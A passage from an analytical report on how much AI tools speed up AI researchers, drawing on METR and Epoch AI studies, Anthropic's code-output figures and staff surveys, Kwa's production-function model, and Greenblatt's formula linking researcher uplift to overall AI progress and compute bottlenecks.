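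METR regards these figures as rough upper limits on the true gain, partly because of task substitution. It checked eight pull requests by one staff member and judged that 3.5 of them, accounting for about 47% of the estimated hours, were work the person wouldn't have done without AI. If that work had been worthless, a factor of 4 would fall to about 2.1. The work was presumably worth something, so the true figure would lie between the two.

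The method also covers only the part of the day that people spend with Claude Code. Someone who spends four hours on coding that would otherwise take sixteen, and another four hours in meetings, has a factor of 2.5 for the whole day, not 4. METR compared the language model's estimates with human ones on only 34 examples. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones, but were more often too high than too low. When several staff estimated their own savings at the end of a day, every answer was below the figure from the transcripts.

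The person with a factor of 13 kept more than two agents working at once on average, while the others mostly ran just one. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed gains from running agents in parallel. But the extra agents may mostly have done work of little value, and we can't tell from the transcripts whether they did.

Epoch AI applied a similar method to engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. It had three language models estimate how long each of 7,524 merged pull requests would have taken one engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then added up the estimated hours for each working day of 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8.2% of those days, up from 2.0% a year earlier.

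The early figure is based on only 101 days. In the second half of 2025, with about 1,000 days of data, the share was around 1%, so most of the increase came in 2026. The share of days with at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from about 7% to 25% over the same period.

No engineer can do more than 24 hours of work by hand in a day, so days with estimates above that are strong evidence of help from AI if the estimates are right. But the highest of the three estimates for a pull request was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats the estimated hours as an upper limit on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The trend is more reliable than the level because a model that consistently overestimates would do so in both years, although growing task substitution could still make the trend look steeper than it is.

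### What technical workers report

In a survey, researchers can ask people directly about the value of their work. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, academics, founders and managers who worked with AI. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken 3 times as long without it. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. The reported gain in value was smaller than the reported gain in speed, as expected from task substitution, but METR was surprised that the difference wasn't larger.

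A researcher might spend a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and work no faster the rest of the time. The average speedup, weighted by time spent, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9, but the only extra thing the researcher has produced is the website.

The survey's sample was weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusual experiences with AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the first trial, which may have made their answers more accurate or just more cautious. METR also looked at the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

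Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory. If they overstated both years by the same proportion, the multiplier still grew by about half, which is consistent with the evidence from Codex and with METR's impression from its second trial that AI had become more useful. These sources agree much more closely on the direction of the change than on its size.

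### Anthropic's code and staff surveys

Anthropic has published more about its own productivity than its competitors have, and its figures come from the kind of organisation that matters most here. It reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits in early 2025, before Claude Code. This share doesn't measure productivity by itself, because Claude could write 80% of the code while the company produced no more than before.

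The more useful figure is the code output ratio, which is code produced per person now divided by code produced per person before AI tools. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, started to climb in 2025 when Claude became able to run code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as Claude began to work longer without help. The timing makes AI the obvious explanation. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines written, so engineers had little reason to inflate the count.

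Even so, Anthropic calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The GitHub study suggests how large the overstatement could be. Among its developers, interactive agents multiplied lines of code by a similar factor, 8.4, but raised pull requests by only 65% and releases by 20%. Those developers were mostly working part-time on public projects with older models, so the same ratios may not hold at Anthropic. But the results show that eight times the code can come with a far smaller rise in finished software, and not all of that software necessarily helps research.

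Poor code could also produce a high ratio if Claude writes ten lines where a good programmer would write three. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about quality, but many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. The company also has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Human reviewers still can't keep up, so human review has become a new bottleneck, as the GitHub study would suggest.

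Anthropic has also surveyed its staff for its system cards, the long reports on capabilities and risks that it publishes with each major model. According to METR, the early surveys, in the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each had fewer than 20 respondents. For Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Respondents whose estimates differ this much may be doing very different work, or they may have understood the question differently.

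Two surveys covered Claude Mythos Preview, each asking a different question. In the smaller one, Anthropic asked 18 people whether the model could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that discussing the question with respondents would have lowered both numbers, as it had with the previous model. Respondents listed weaknesses including judgement, checking its own work, and managing vague tasks that last a week.

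The larger survey, in March 2026, covered 130 people from across the research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Anthropic finds it plausible that many of its staff do their core work several times faster, but expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR found that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them.

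The wording is meant to exclude task substitution. If staff had answered only about the tasks they would have done anyway, the reported figure of four would be the gain on old tasks, and by Cunningham and Whitfill's rule the gain in value would be at least as large. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys think instead of the tasks they do now, which would push their answers above the gain in value. Such answers are compatible with the wording, because a researcher can stay on the same kind of project and still fill the week with extra charts and tools. METR recommends asking about value, and prioritizing managers or productivity researchers over the staff themselves.

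The median rose from twice the output with Opus 4.6 to four times with Mythos Preview. This increase is equally hard to interpret, because the two groups differed in size and perhaps in how they used AI, and they were asked different questions. Asking the same people the same question after each new model would measure change much better.

Anthropic now has other internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research. It says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that these measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic removed many of them from the public version of its August risk report because it considered them too sensitive, so outsiders can't compare them with the eightfold rise in code or the fourfold estimate from staff.

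## From more code to more research

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as they did before AI tools, but that doesn't mean the company does eight times as much research. How much the extra code raises researcher uplift depends on how much of the job was coding to begin with, and on whether more code can make up for a shortage of the other things research needs.

### When the mix of work stays fixed

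Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's forty-hour week, and every project needs code and other work in the same proportions as before. If coding becomes three times faster, the twenty hours of coding shrink to 6.7 and the other twenty stay as they are. The week's work now takes 26.7 hours, so the researcher works 1.5 times faster overall. The general rule is

U = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/g)

where U is researcher uplift, a is the share of time that went to coding before AI, and g is the coding speedup. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster.

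Under Amdahl's law, when a is one half, no coding speedup can bring U to 2, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before. A tenfold coding speedup gives an uplift of 1.82 and a hundredfold speedup gives 1.98, so even a large further gain in coding would speed up research very little.

But the law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. When code takes less time to write, a team may test three versions of an idea instead of debating for an afternoon which one to test. This replaces some of the team's thinking with code, so its uplift can exceed the limit.

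### When researchers can shift their time

Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula that takes the amount of each input and returns the value of the output. Kwa uses one with two inputs, code and all other research work:

Y = [a · C^r + (1 − a) · W^r]^(1/r), with r = (s − 1)/s

Here Y is the value of the research, and C and W are the amounts of code and other work, each as a multiple of its level before AI. The elasticity of substitution, s, has the same role as σ in the formula for the GitHub data. If the time needed for a unit of code falls by 1% relative to other work, researchers who maximize the value of their output will raise the ratio of code to other work by about s%.

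When s, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, is 1, researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding, because the extra code they want exactly offsets the time they save on each piece. When s is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and researchers move time from coding to the work that now limits their progress. When s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers move time towards coding. When s is 0, the inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

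Assuming that researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, and that AI speeds up only their coding, uplift is

U = (a · g^(s−1) + 1 − a)^(1/(s−1))

In the example of a threefold coding speedup on half the work, U is 1.5 when s is 0, 1.73 when s is 1, and 2 when s is 2. With perfect substitutes, researchers would only code, and U would be 3.

Nobody outside the company knows g for Anthropic, but it has published the code output ratio, M. This ratio equals the coding speedup multiplied by the change in time spent coding. Kwa combines this with the best division of time to get

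M = g^s / U^(s−1)

When s is 1, M equals g and the formula for uplift becomes U = M^a.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

In July 2026, Kwa applied these formulas to Anthropic, with M = 8 and a = 0.5. The table shows what each value of s would require.

| s | Coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Other work, compared with before AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
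| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 1.93× | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 1.66× | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 1.00× | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 0.34× | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 0.11× | 3.07 |

In the row where s is 0.5, researchers have cut their coding from half their time to about a sixth but still produce eight times as much code, so each hour of coding must yield about 23 times as much. They spend the freed hours on other work and get 1.66 times as much of it done. Uplift is therefore 2.75, close to the 2.83 they would reach if they split their time as before.

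These numbers are impossible if coding and other research work are perfect complements. Even if code took no time, researchers could only double their other work. They would have no use for more than double the code, so M could not exceed 2. Kwa also thinks it is reasonable to believe that the coding speedup is below 23 and that Anthropic's contributors spend more than 17% of their time coding. Both imply that s is at least 0.5.

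The estimates of uplift in the table are close together, although s is highly uncertain. If we knew only that coding was eight times faster, U could range from 2.18 to 4.5 as s goes from 0.5 to 2. Knowing instead that code output rose eightfold narrows the range to between 2.75 and 2.91, because the amount of code people choose to write reflects how valuable it is to them. If code were both very quick to write and very valuable, they would have written more than eight times as much, and if it were neither, they would have written less.

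This precision is partly luck, because Anthropic's ratio in the second quarter happened to be close to 7.4 (e²), the value of M at which Kwa shows U is least sensitive to s. The ratio is rising, and Kwa's extrapolation puts it above ten by the end of June. At an M of 20, the same range of s would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. Code output would no longer be a precise guide, though it would still be a better one than coding speed.

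The estimate is also much more sensitive to a than to s. Kwa set a to one half, roughly the median of the values people considered reasonable when asked, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. With s at 1, an a of 0.6 gives an uplift of 3.5, and an a of one third gives exactly 2. So if coding took up less than a third of research work before AI, the estimated uplift is below 2, even if all the extra code is as good as the old.

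### Whether the extra code is worth as much

The calculation gives every new line of code the same value as an old one. With a = 0.5 and s = 1, uplift is the square root of the rise in useful code, so it is below 2 if useful code has risen less than fourfold. Measured output has risen eightfold, so to argue that uplift is below 2, critics need to show that more than half of current output is padding, low-value work or something other than research.

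AI may use more lines to do the same job. Kwa found that ten programmers in METR's first trial added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's ratio of 8 by the middle estimate, 1.83, would reduce it to 4.4 and uplift to about 2.1. Using the upper end would reduce uplift to 1.76.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. To account for this, the newer models would have to be far wordier than their predecessors, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't. However, people who produce code this fast may stop reading it, and then nobody removes the padding. Anthropic could check this by having a model remove unneeded lines from samples of human and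 AI code and comparing how much each shrinks.

Other code does something new but of little value. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. In a 2025 survey of its staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks nobody would have done otherwise. If 27% of today's code were worthless, uplift would fall from 2.83 to 2.42. However, the survey measured work rather than lines of code, and the share may have grown since.

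The production function already assumes that each extra piece of code adds less value than the one before. But it also assumes that s stays the same however cheap code becomes, and Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, warns that this is risky when the savings are large. He gives the example of an invention that cuts the price of gold by 99%. People who never bought gold might start spending 1% of their income on it. Everything they now buy would have cost about twice their income at the old prices, yet they are only slightly better off. A formula fitted to their behaviour at the old price would not predict how much gold they would buy at the new one, or what it would be worth to them.

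In Cunningham and Whitfill's formal model, speedups on tasks that AI has newly made quick can overstate value without limit. Kwa argues that the overstatement is limited in practice. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on such tasks. Even at a 25-fold speedup, if someone chooses to spend an hour on one of these tasks instead of writing important code by hand, the result must be worth at least as much as an hour of the important code. That result would have taken 25 hours without AI, so each of those hours is worth at least 4% as much as an hour of important code, even if the result is barely useful.

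AI probably also helps less with code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa models this by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes kinds that are hard to substitute for each other. If programmers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise in lines would imply a speedup of about 23 on low-stakes code and 2.8 on high-stakes code, and an uplift of 2.49. Other splits that Kwa considers plausible give an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's formula for value weights the two kinds inconsistently when the split is unequal. Applying the main formula for U to both kinds gives about 2.4 to 2.8. With either formula, this objection alone doesn't bring uplift below 2.

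### Whose code Anthropic counts

Anthropic's figure covers everyone who merges code, including people who build products for customers. Suppose product code and research code were each half of the total before AI, and product code then rose twelvefold while research code rose fourfold. The company would still report an eightfold increase, but the uplift of its researchers would be 2 rather than 2.83. Kwa accepts that research would have sped up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs, but sees no problem if the gains went to engineers who maintain the systems that researchers use. The count also leaves out scripts that researchers run without merging, so it may miss much of the code behind experiments.

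A change in who contributes could also distort the average. Anthropic divides by the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average would rise if occasional contributors stopped coding. Kwa thinks this is unlikely. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose, which supports Kwa's view.

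### Whether researchers divide their time well

Kwa's method also assumes that researchers write code only when it is the best use of their time. But they may write it because it is fun, easier than deciding what to study next, or expected by the company. An Anthropic employee quoted in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. People who overrate AI, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, will also give it tasks they should do themselves. Kwa thinks those programmers overrated AI partly because they were inexperienced with the tools, which Anthropic's staff are not.

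Kwa doesn't estimate this effect, but the production function lets us work out an example. Suppose s is 0.5 and researchers should cut coding to 17% of their time, but out of habit they still spend half their time on it. An eightfold rise in code then requires a coding speedup of only eight. Because they do no more of the other work than before, uplift is 1.78 instead of 2.75. If code and the other work were perfect complements, the extra code would be wasted and uplift would be 1.

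The same eightfold figure can therefore support opposite conclusions. Kwa assumes that researchers use their time well and infers that code and other work can't be strong complements. Someone who already believes the two are strong complements will infer that researchers are writing too much code.

Some evidence from ordinary software work points to strong complements. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose less. With AI agents, reviews took longer, involved more comments and more often led to revisions. The GitHub study's elasticity of 0.25 also points to strong complements, but it applies to autocomplete, not agents. Both studies concern the steps from code to software. Code may substitute more easily for other parts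 of research, such as when a team runs an extra experiment instead of debating its likely result.

Data on how researchers spend their time would help settle this. Cunningham shows how to estimate the elasticity, s, from time shares before and after AI, as long as people divide their time well. If coding at Anthropic had fallen from 50% of researchers' time to 30%, an eightfold rise in code would imply a coding speedup of about 13 times and an s of about 0.67. If the share hadn't changed, s would be 1.

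The workforce study offers only hints about these shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meeting time rose 16% in a year among technical staff who don't manage anyone, and that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. These figures fit a shift from coding towards coordination, which would put s below 1. But for someone who used to spend ten hours a week in meetings, a 16% rise adds less than two hours, which alone is far too little to bring coding down to 17% of the week. It is also unclear whether time spent directing agents should count as coding.

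### Relying on one metric

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, agrees with Kwa that an uplift of 2 is plausible, but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one number, because "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully" at this stage. Several moderate errors could also combine. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's ratio falls from 8 to around 2.5, and uplift to about 1.6. Neither assumption is extreme, and neither alone would bring uplift below 2.

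Kwa considers an uplift below 2 possible but unlikely, because the errors would have to be large and AI would also have to give little help with work other than coding. The basic calculation assumes AI gives no help with that other work. If AI sped it up by a factor of just 1.3, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa weighs the objections and settles on a central guess of about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents alone. Under Rush's assumptions, the same 1.3 speedup on other work would raise uplift only to about 1.8, so the disagreement is mainly about how much of the code is useful.

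Kwa's guess falls between the survey medians, which were a gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey and a fourfold gain in output in Anthropic's. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) uses neither self-reports nor lines of code. The pilot randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Wordy code or extra features couldn't inflate this result, because only the program's running time counted. But the pilot compared two AI models rather than work with and without AI, and it covered one kind of research work with a well-specified task. Researcher uplift also depends on work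 for which nobody can write such a test.

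## From more research to faster AI progress

AI can help researchers prepare experiments faster, but the experiments still need chips and time to run. Suppose a team has enough compute to run ten experiments a week and used to prepare ten a week. With AI, it prepares forty but can still run only ten. The team benefits from being able to pick the ten most promising, but it doesn't learn four times as much.

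Small trials only partly relieve the compute shortage. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas work at large scale but not at small scale. For example, training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate.

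Experiments use most of the chips that companies devote to development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. AI agents now compete with those experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months.

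### From researcher uplift to overall progress

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed a rough formula for the research speedup:

research speedup = uplift^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Uplift here means researcher uplift, and experiment compute is expressed as a multiple of the current amount. Because the exponents sum to 1, a company whose staff worked four times as fast and had four times the experiment compute would improve its methods four times as fast. If experiment compute stays the same, the second term is 1, and an uplift of 4 gives a research speedup of 4^0.55, or about 2.14.

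Faster researchers don't speed up the third of AI progress that Greenblatt attributes to growth in training compute, so his second formula is:

overall progress speedup = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3

An uplift of 4 therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.75. Kwa's main estimate for Anthropic, an uplift of 2.83, gives a research speedup of about 1.77 and an overall speedup of about 1.5. Greenblatt's guess in April was a much lower uplift of about 1.55, which gives an overall speedup of less than 1.2. Kwa made his estimate three months later, from data on a period when Anthropic's code output was rising quickly, so part of the difference may be a real increase in uplift.

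To double overall progress, the research speedup has to reach 2.5, because the third of progress that comes from training compute doesn't change. That takes an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa's threshold of about 3.5 is lower because it is the uplift needed for a research speedup of 2, which makes overall progress only about 1.7 times as fast.

### How much uplift a doubling would take

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent on uplift, with the exponent on experiment compute making up the rest. The table shows how much the choice of exponents changes the results when experiment compute is fixed.

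| Exponent on uplift | Overall speedup at an uplift of 2.83 | Overall speedup at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.71 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported were a true measure of uplift, it would already be enough for a doubling at an exponent of 0.7, but far from enough at 0.3. If training compute accounted for half of progress instead of a third, a doubling would take an uplift of about 7.4, even with Greenblatt's preferred exponents.

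The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has a more detailed model. As Greenblatt understands it, a doubling in that model requires an uplift of about 8. His formula is a simplified version of that model with somewhat different constants, so the gap between 5.3 and 8 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

Anthropic took a very different view in April, estimating in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Since its staff had reported a fourfold gain, this suggests a threshold of about 40. Greenblatt objected that an uplift of 40 would do far more than double progress. His formula gives an overall speedup of 5.4, although he intends it only for increases of up to about thirtyfold. For the threshold to be 40, the exponent on uplift would have to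 be about 0.25, below the lowest value he considers plausible.

Anthropic may have meant something else. Greenblatt suggests that the survey may mostly capture staff's general impressions, in which case an answer of 40 could correspond to a much smaller true uplift. But this reading doesn't fully resolve the problem with the statement, because ten times his low estimate of 1.55 would still more than triple overall progress under his formula. He asked Anthropic to publish its reasoning or let outsiders review it. This matters because a company that believes it is a factor of ten away from a doubling has less reason to prepare than one that believes it is most of the way there.

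### Whether a shortage of chips sets a ceiling

In Greenblatt's formula, fast enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. Erdil and Barnett (2025), in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, doubt this. They argue that research needs both thought and data from experiments, and that more of one probably can't fully replace the other. They knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in AI research, so they used the figure for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. At that value, they say, a surge driven by AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would end before software became ten times as efficient.

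In the production function from the previous section, if labour and experiment compute have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.7, even infinitely fast researchers could speed up research only about fivefold, because they would still have to wait for the same experiments. This ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts it at around thirtyfold for an elasticity of about 0.83. The ceiling also depends on which input is scarcer now. If labour were scarcer and had 70% of the weight, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.7 would be about seventeenfold.

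None of these ceilings rules out a doubling of overall progress, which needs a research speedup of only 2.5. With equal weights, reaching that speedup would take an uplift of about 12 at an elasticity of 0.7, compared with about 6 at an elasticity of 1. The manufacturing comparison is therefore a much stronger argument against runaway growth than against a doubling.

Erdil and Barnett also point out that programmers have automated much of their own work, first with ready-made software libraries and then with AI tools, and that each step helped research only a little. This is fair evidence about partial automation, but weaker evidence about AI that can also design and interpret the experiments. They acknowledge that all their evidence is low quality and that AI research may be unusual.

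Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more compute per employee the companies bought in response, the higher the elasticity.

In their baseline version, Whitfill and Wu measured research compute as a raw quantity and found an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. This would make labour an excellent substitute for compute. In the other version, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models. Those models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though a unit of compute has become cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of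 −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is well within the margin of error. An elasticity of zero would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. The headcounts include product and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources. Research compute is the weakest figure. Whitfill and Wu used a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, given the later estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as OpenAI's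 final training runs.

Ho and Whitfill concluded in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that better evidence would have to come from experiments. A company could randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra chips to others, then compare their results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected doubling both to help far more than doubling either one, this would point to researchers and compute being strong complements.

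### Getting more from each experiment

People who expect a large speedup reply that researchers could learn more from the same number of chips, for example by choosing better experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. Its 2025 models beat the humans 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than experts. If a model could reliably tell which thirty of the forty ideas to drop, the queue for chips would matter much less.

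AI can also reduce the compute that each experiment uses, by preventing crashes, stopping hopeless runs early and making the software run faster. For example, AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1%. If AI instead halved the compute needed for a typical experiment, the effect would be the same as doubling experiment compute, which multiplies the research speedup by 2^0.45, or about 1.37. With an uplift of 4, overall progress would then be about 2.3 times as fast, instead of 1.75 times.

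But that calculation can count the same gain twice. Researchers who worked four times as fast without AI would also have more time to plan experiments and remove waste, so Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 may already include some of the savings. Only savings beyond what faster people would have found should count as extra compute. Some savings also have a limit, since nobody can more than double the speed of chip software that already reaches half of the maximum possible speed, for example.

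Working at a smaller scale has more potential. If researchers could predict a large model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand times as many. Researchers already make such predictions to some extent, so AI would have to make better ones. Josephson's finding suggests that this improvement will be hardest to achieve for the most valuable ideas.

Better training methods relieve the shortage of compute for experiments only if researchers can still learn what they need from models of the old size. A company that needs half the compute to train a given model can run twice as many experiments with that model. But Whitfill and Wu note that the same improvement also makes the newest models more powerful. If useful experiments have to keep up with those models, the company can't run any more experiments than before.

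### Methods that need larger training runs

A shortage of training compute could slow progress even if experiments required no resources. Ho explains that better methods are usually measured by how much compute they save, which can be misleading when a method's benefit grows with the size of the training run.

Ho's main example comes from experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small runs, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance. In runs with thirty times as much compute, it needed 26 times less. If this trend held up to the size of recent frontier models, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times. Most of the advantage came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

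A company that adopts such a method once and then keeps enlarging its training runs will appear to be improving its methods every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how analysts can then mistake the growing benefit of one old idea for a steady supply of new ones. To the extent that this has happened, training compute accounts for more than a third of progress, and AI researchers can speed up a smaller share of that progress than Greenblatt's formula implies.

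The evidence for this is suggestive but far from complete. Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments, and the figure of 20,000 depends on extending the trend to runs about 100,000 times larger. Ho notes that in the year before he wrote, models improved without much growth in training compute, which better training data explains more easily. An AI that produces better data could continue that kind of progress on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Overall, Ho thinks AI would certainly speed up progress, but that limits on compute make an extreme acceleration less likely.

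### Whether a speedup grows or fades

Greenblatt's formula gives the speedup at one moment. It leaves out diminishing returns, where each new improvement takes more effort than the last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that developers can make only once. AI progress has stayed fast partly because companies have kept adding staff and chips.

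A fixed uplift therefore produces only a temporary speedup. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort, which combines staff and compute, has roughly tripled each year, as has the efficiency of training methods. If AI doubles research effort once and then improves no further, methods advance faster for a while, but the growth rate gradually returns to normal as the remaining ideas get harder. Methods eventually become twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, a lead of seven or eight months. To keep methods improving at twice the old rate, research effort would have to grow ninefold each year instead of threefold.

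Feedback could supply that growth, since better methods produce stronger models, which do more research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Tripling the efficiency of methods raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about seven points. By their estimate, the next tripling takes three times the research effort. The seven extra points must therefore triple research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

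The gain so far appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as its staff reported, each point added about 9%. Even this is too high, because it treats a gain in labour as a gain in all research effort. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, the figure falls to about 5%.

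The threshold is just as uncertain, however. Ho thinks methods become about ten times as efficient each year, rather than three, with a plausible range from 2 to 50. If a tripling of research effort produced a tenfold improvement, each ECI point would need to add only about 7%, which lies between the two estimates of the actual gain. Ho's point about larger training runs would raise the threshold, because some of that tenfold improvement may not have come from research effort. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself at present, but has been getting stronger. An average over 16 points could hide a much larger gain from the most recent ones.

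Tadepalli separates two ways AI can strengthen the feedback. It can learn to do more kinds of research task, or it can do more work per chip on the tasks it can already handle. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both, because tasks that still need people would limit progress if AI only did more work per chip, and the company would have to spread the same chips across more work if AI only learned new tasks. For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli estimated how many times it doubles when total research effort doubles. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both numbers to be above 1. His central estimates were 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for work per chip, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. But he left out shortages of experiment compute and training compute, which would make self-sustaining progress harder to achieve.

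A gain limited to coding is especially likely to fade. Suppose a training method has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%. A second tenfold improvement cuts only another 4.5 percentage points of the original total, because the unimproved step now uses nearly all the compute. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are quick to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with designing new kinds of model.

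Feedback can also be strong but limited to a narrow set of skills. Improving AI methods requires only some skills, so models could improve at an accelerating rate at optimising code and training while improving more slowly at other work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration across all skills, although a narrow system might discover something that helps with all of them, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

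Over a longer period, revenue from stronger models pays for more chips, easing the compute shortages. A remaining human bottleneck could disappear more suddenly. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly all its research but still depends on people to set the overall direction. Measures of its automation would be high, but its progress would hardly have sped up. If AI then took over that last task, the measures would barely change, but progress could accelerate dramatically.

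## Detecting a faster trend in capability

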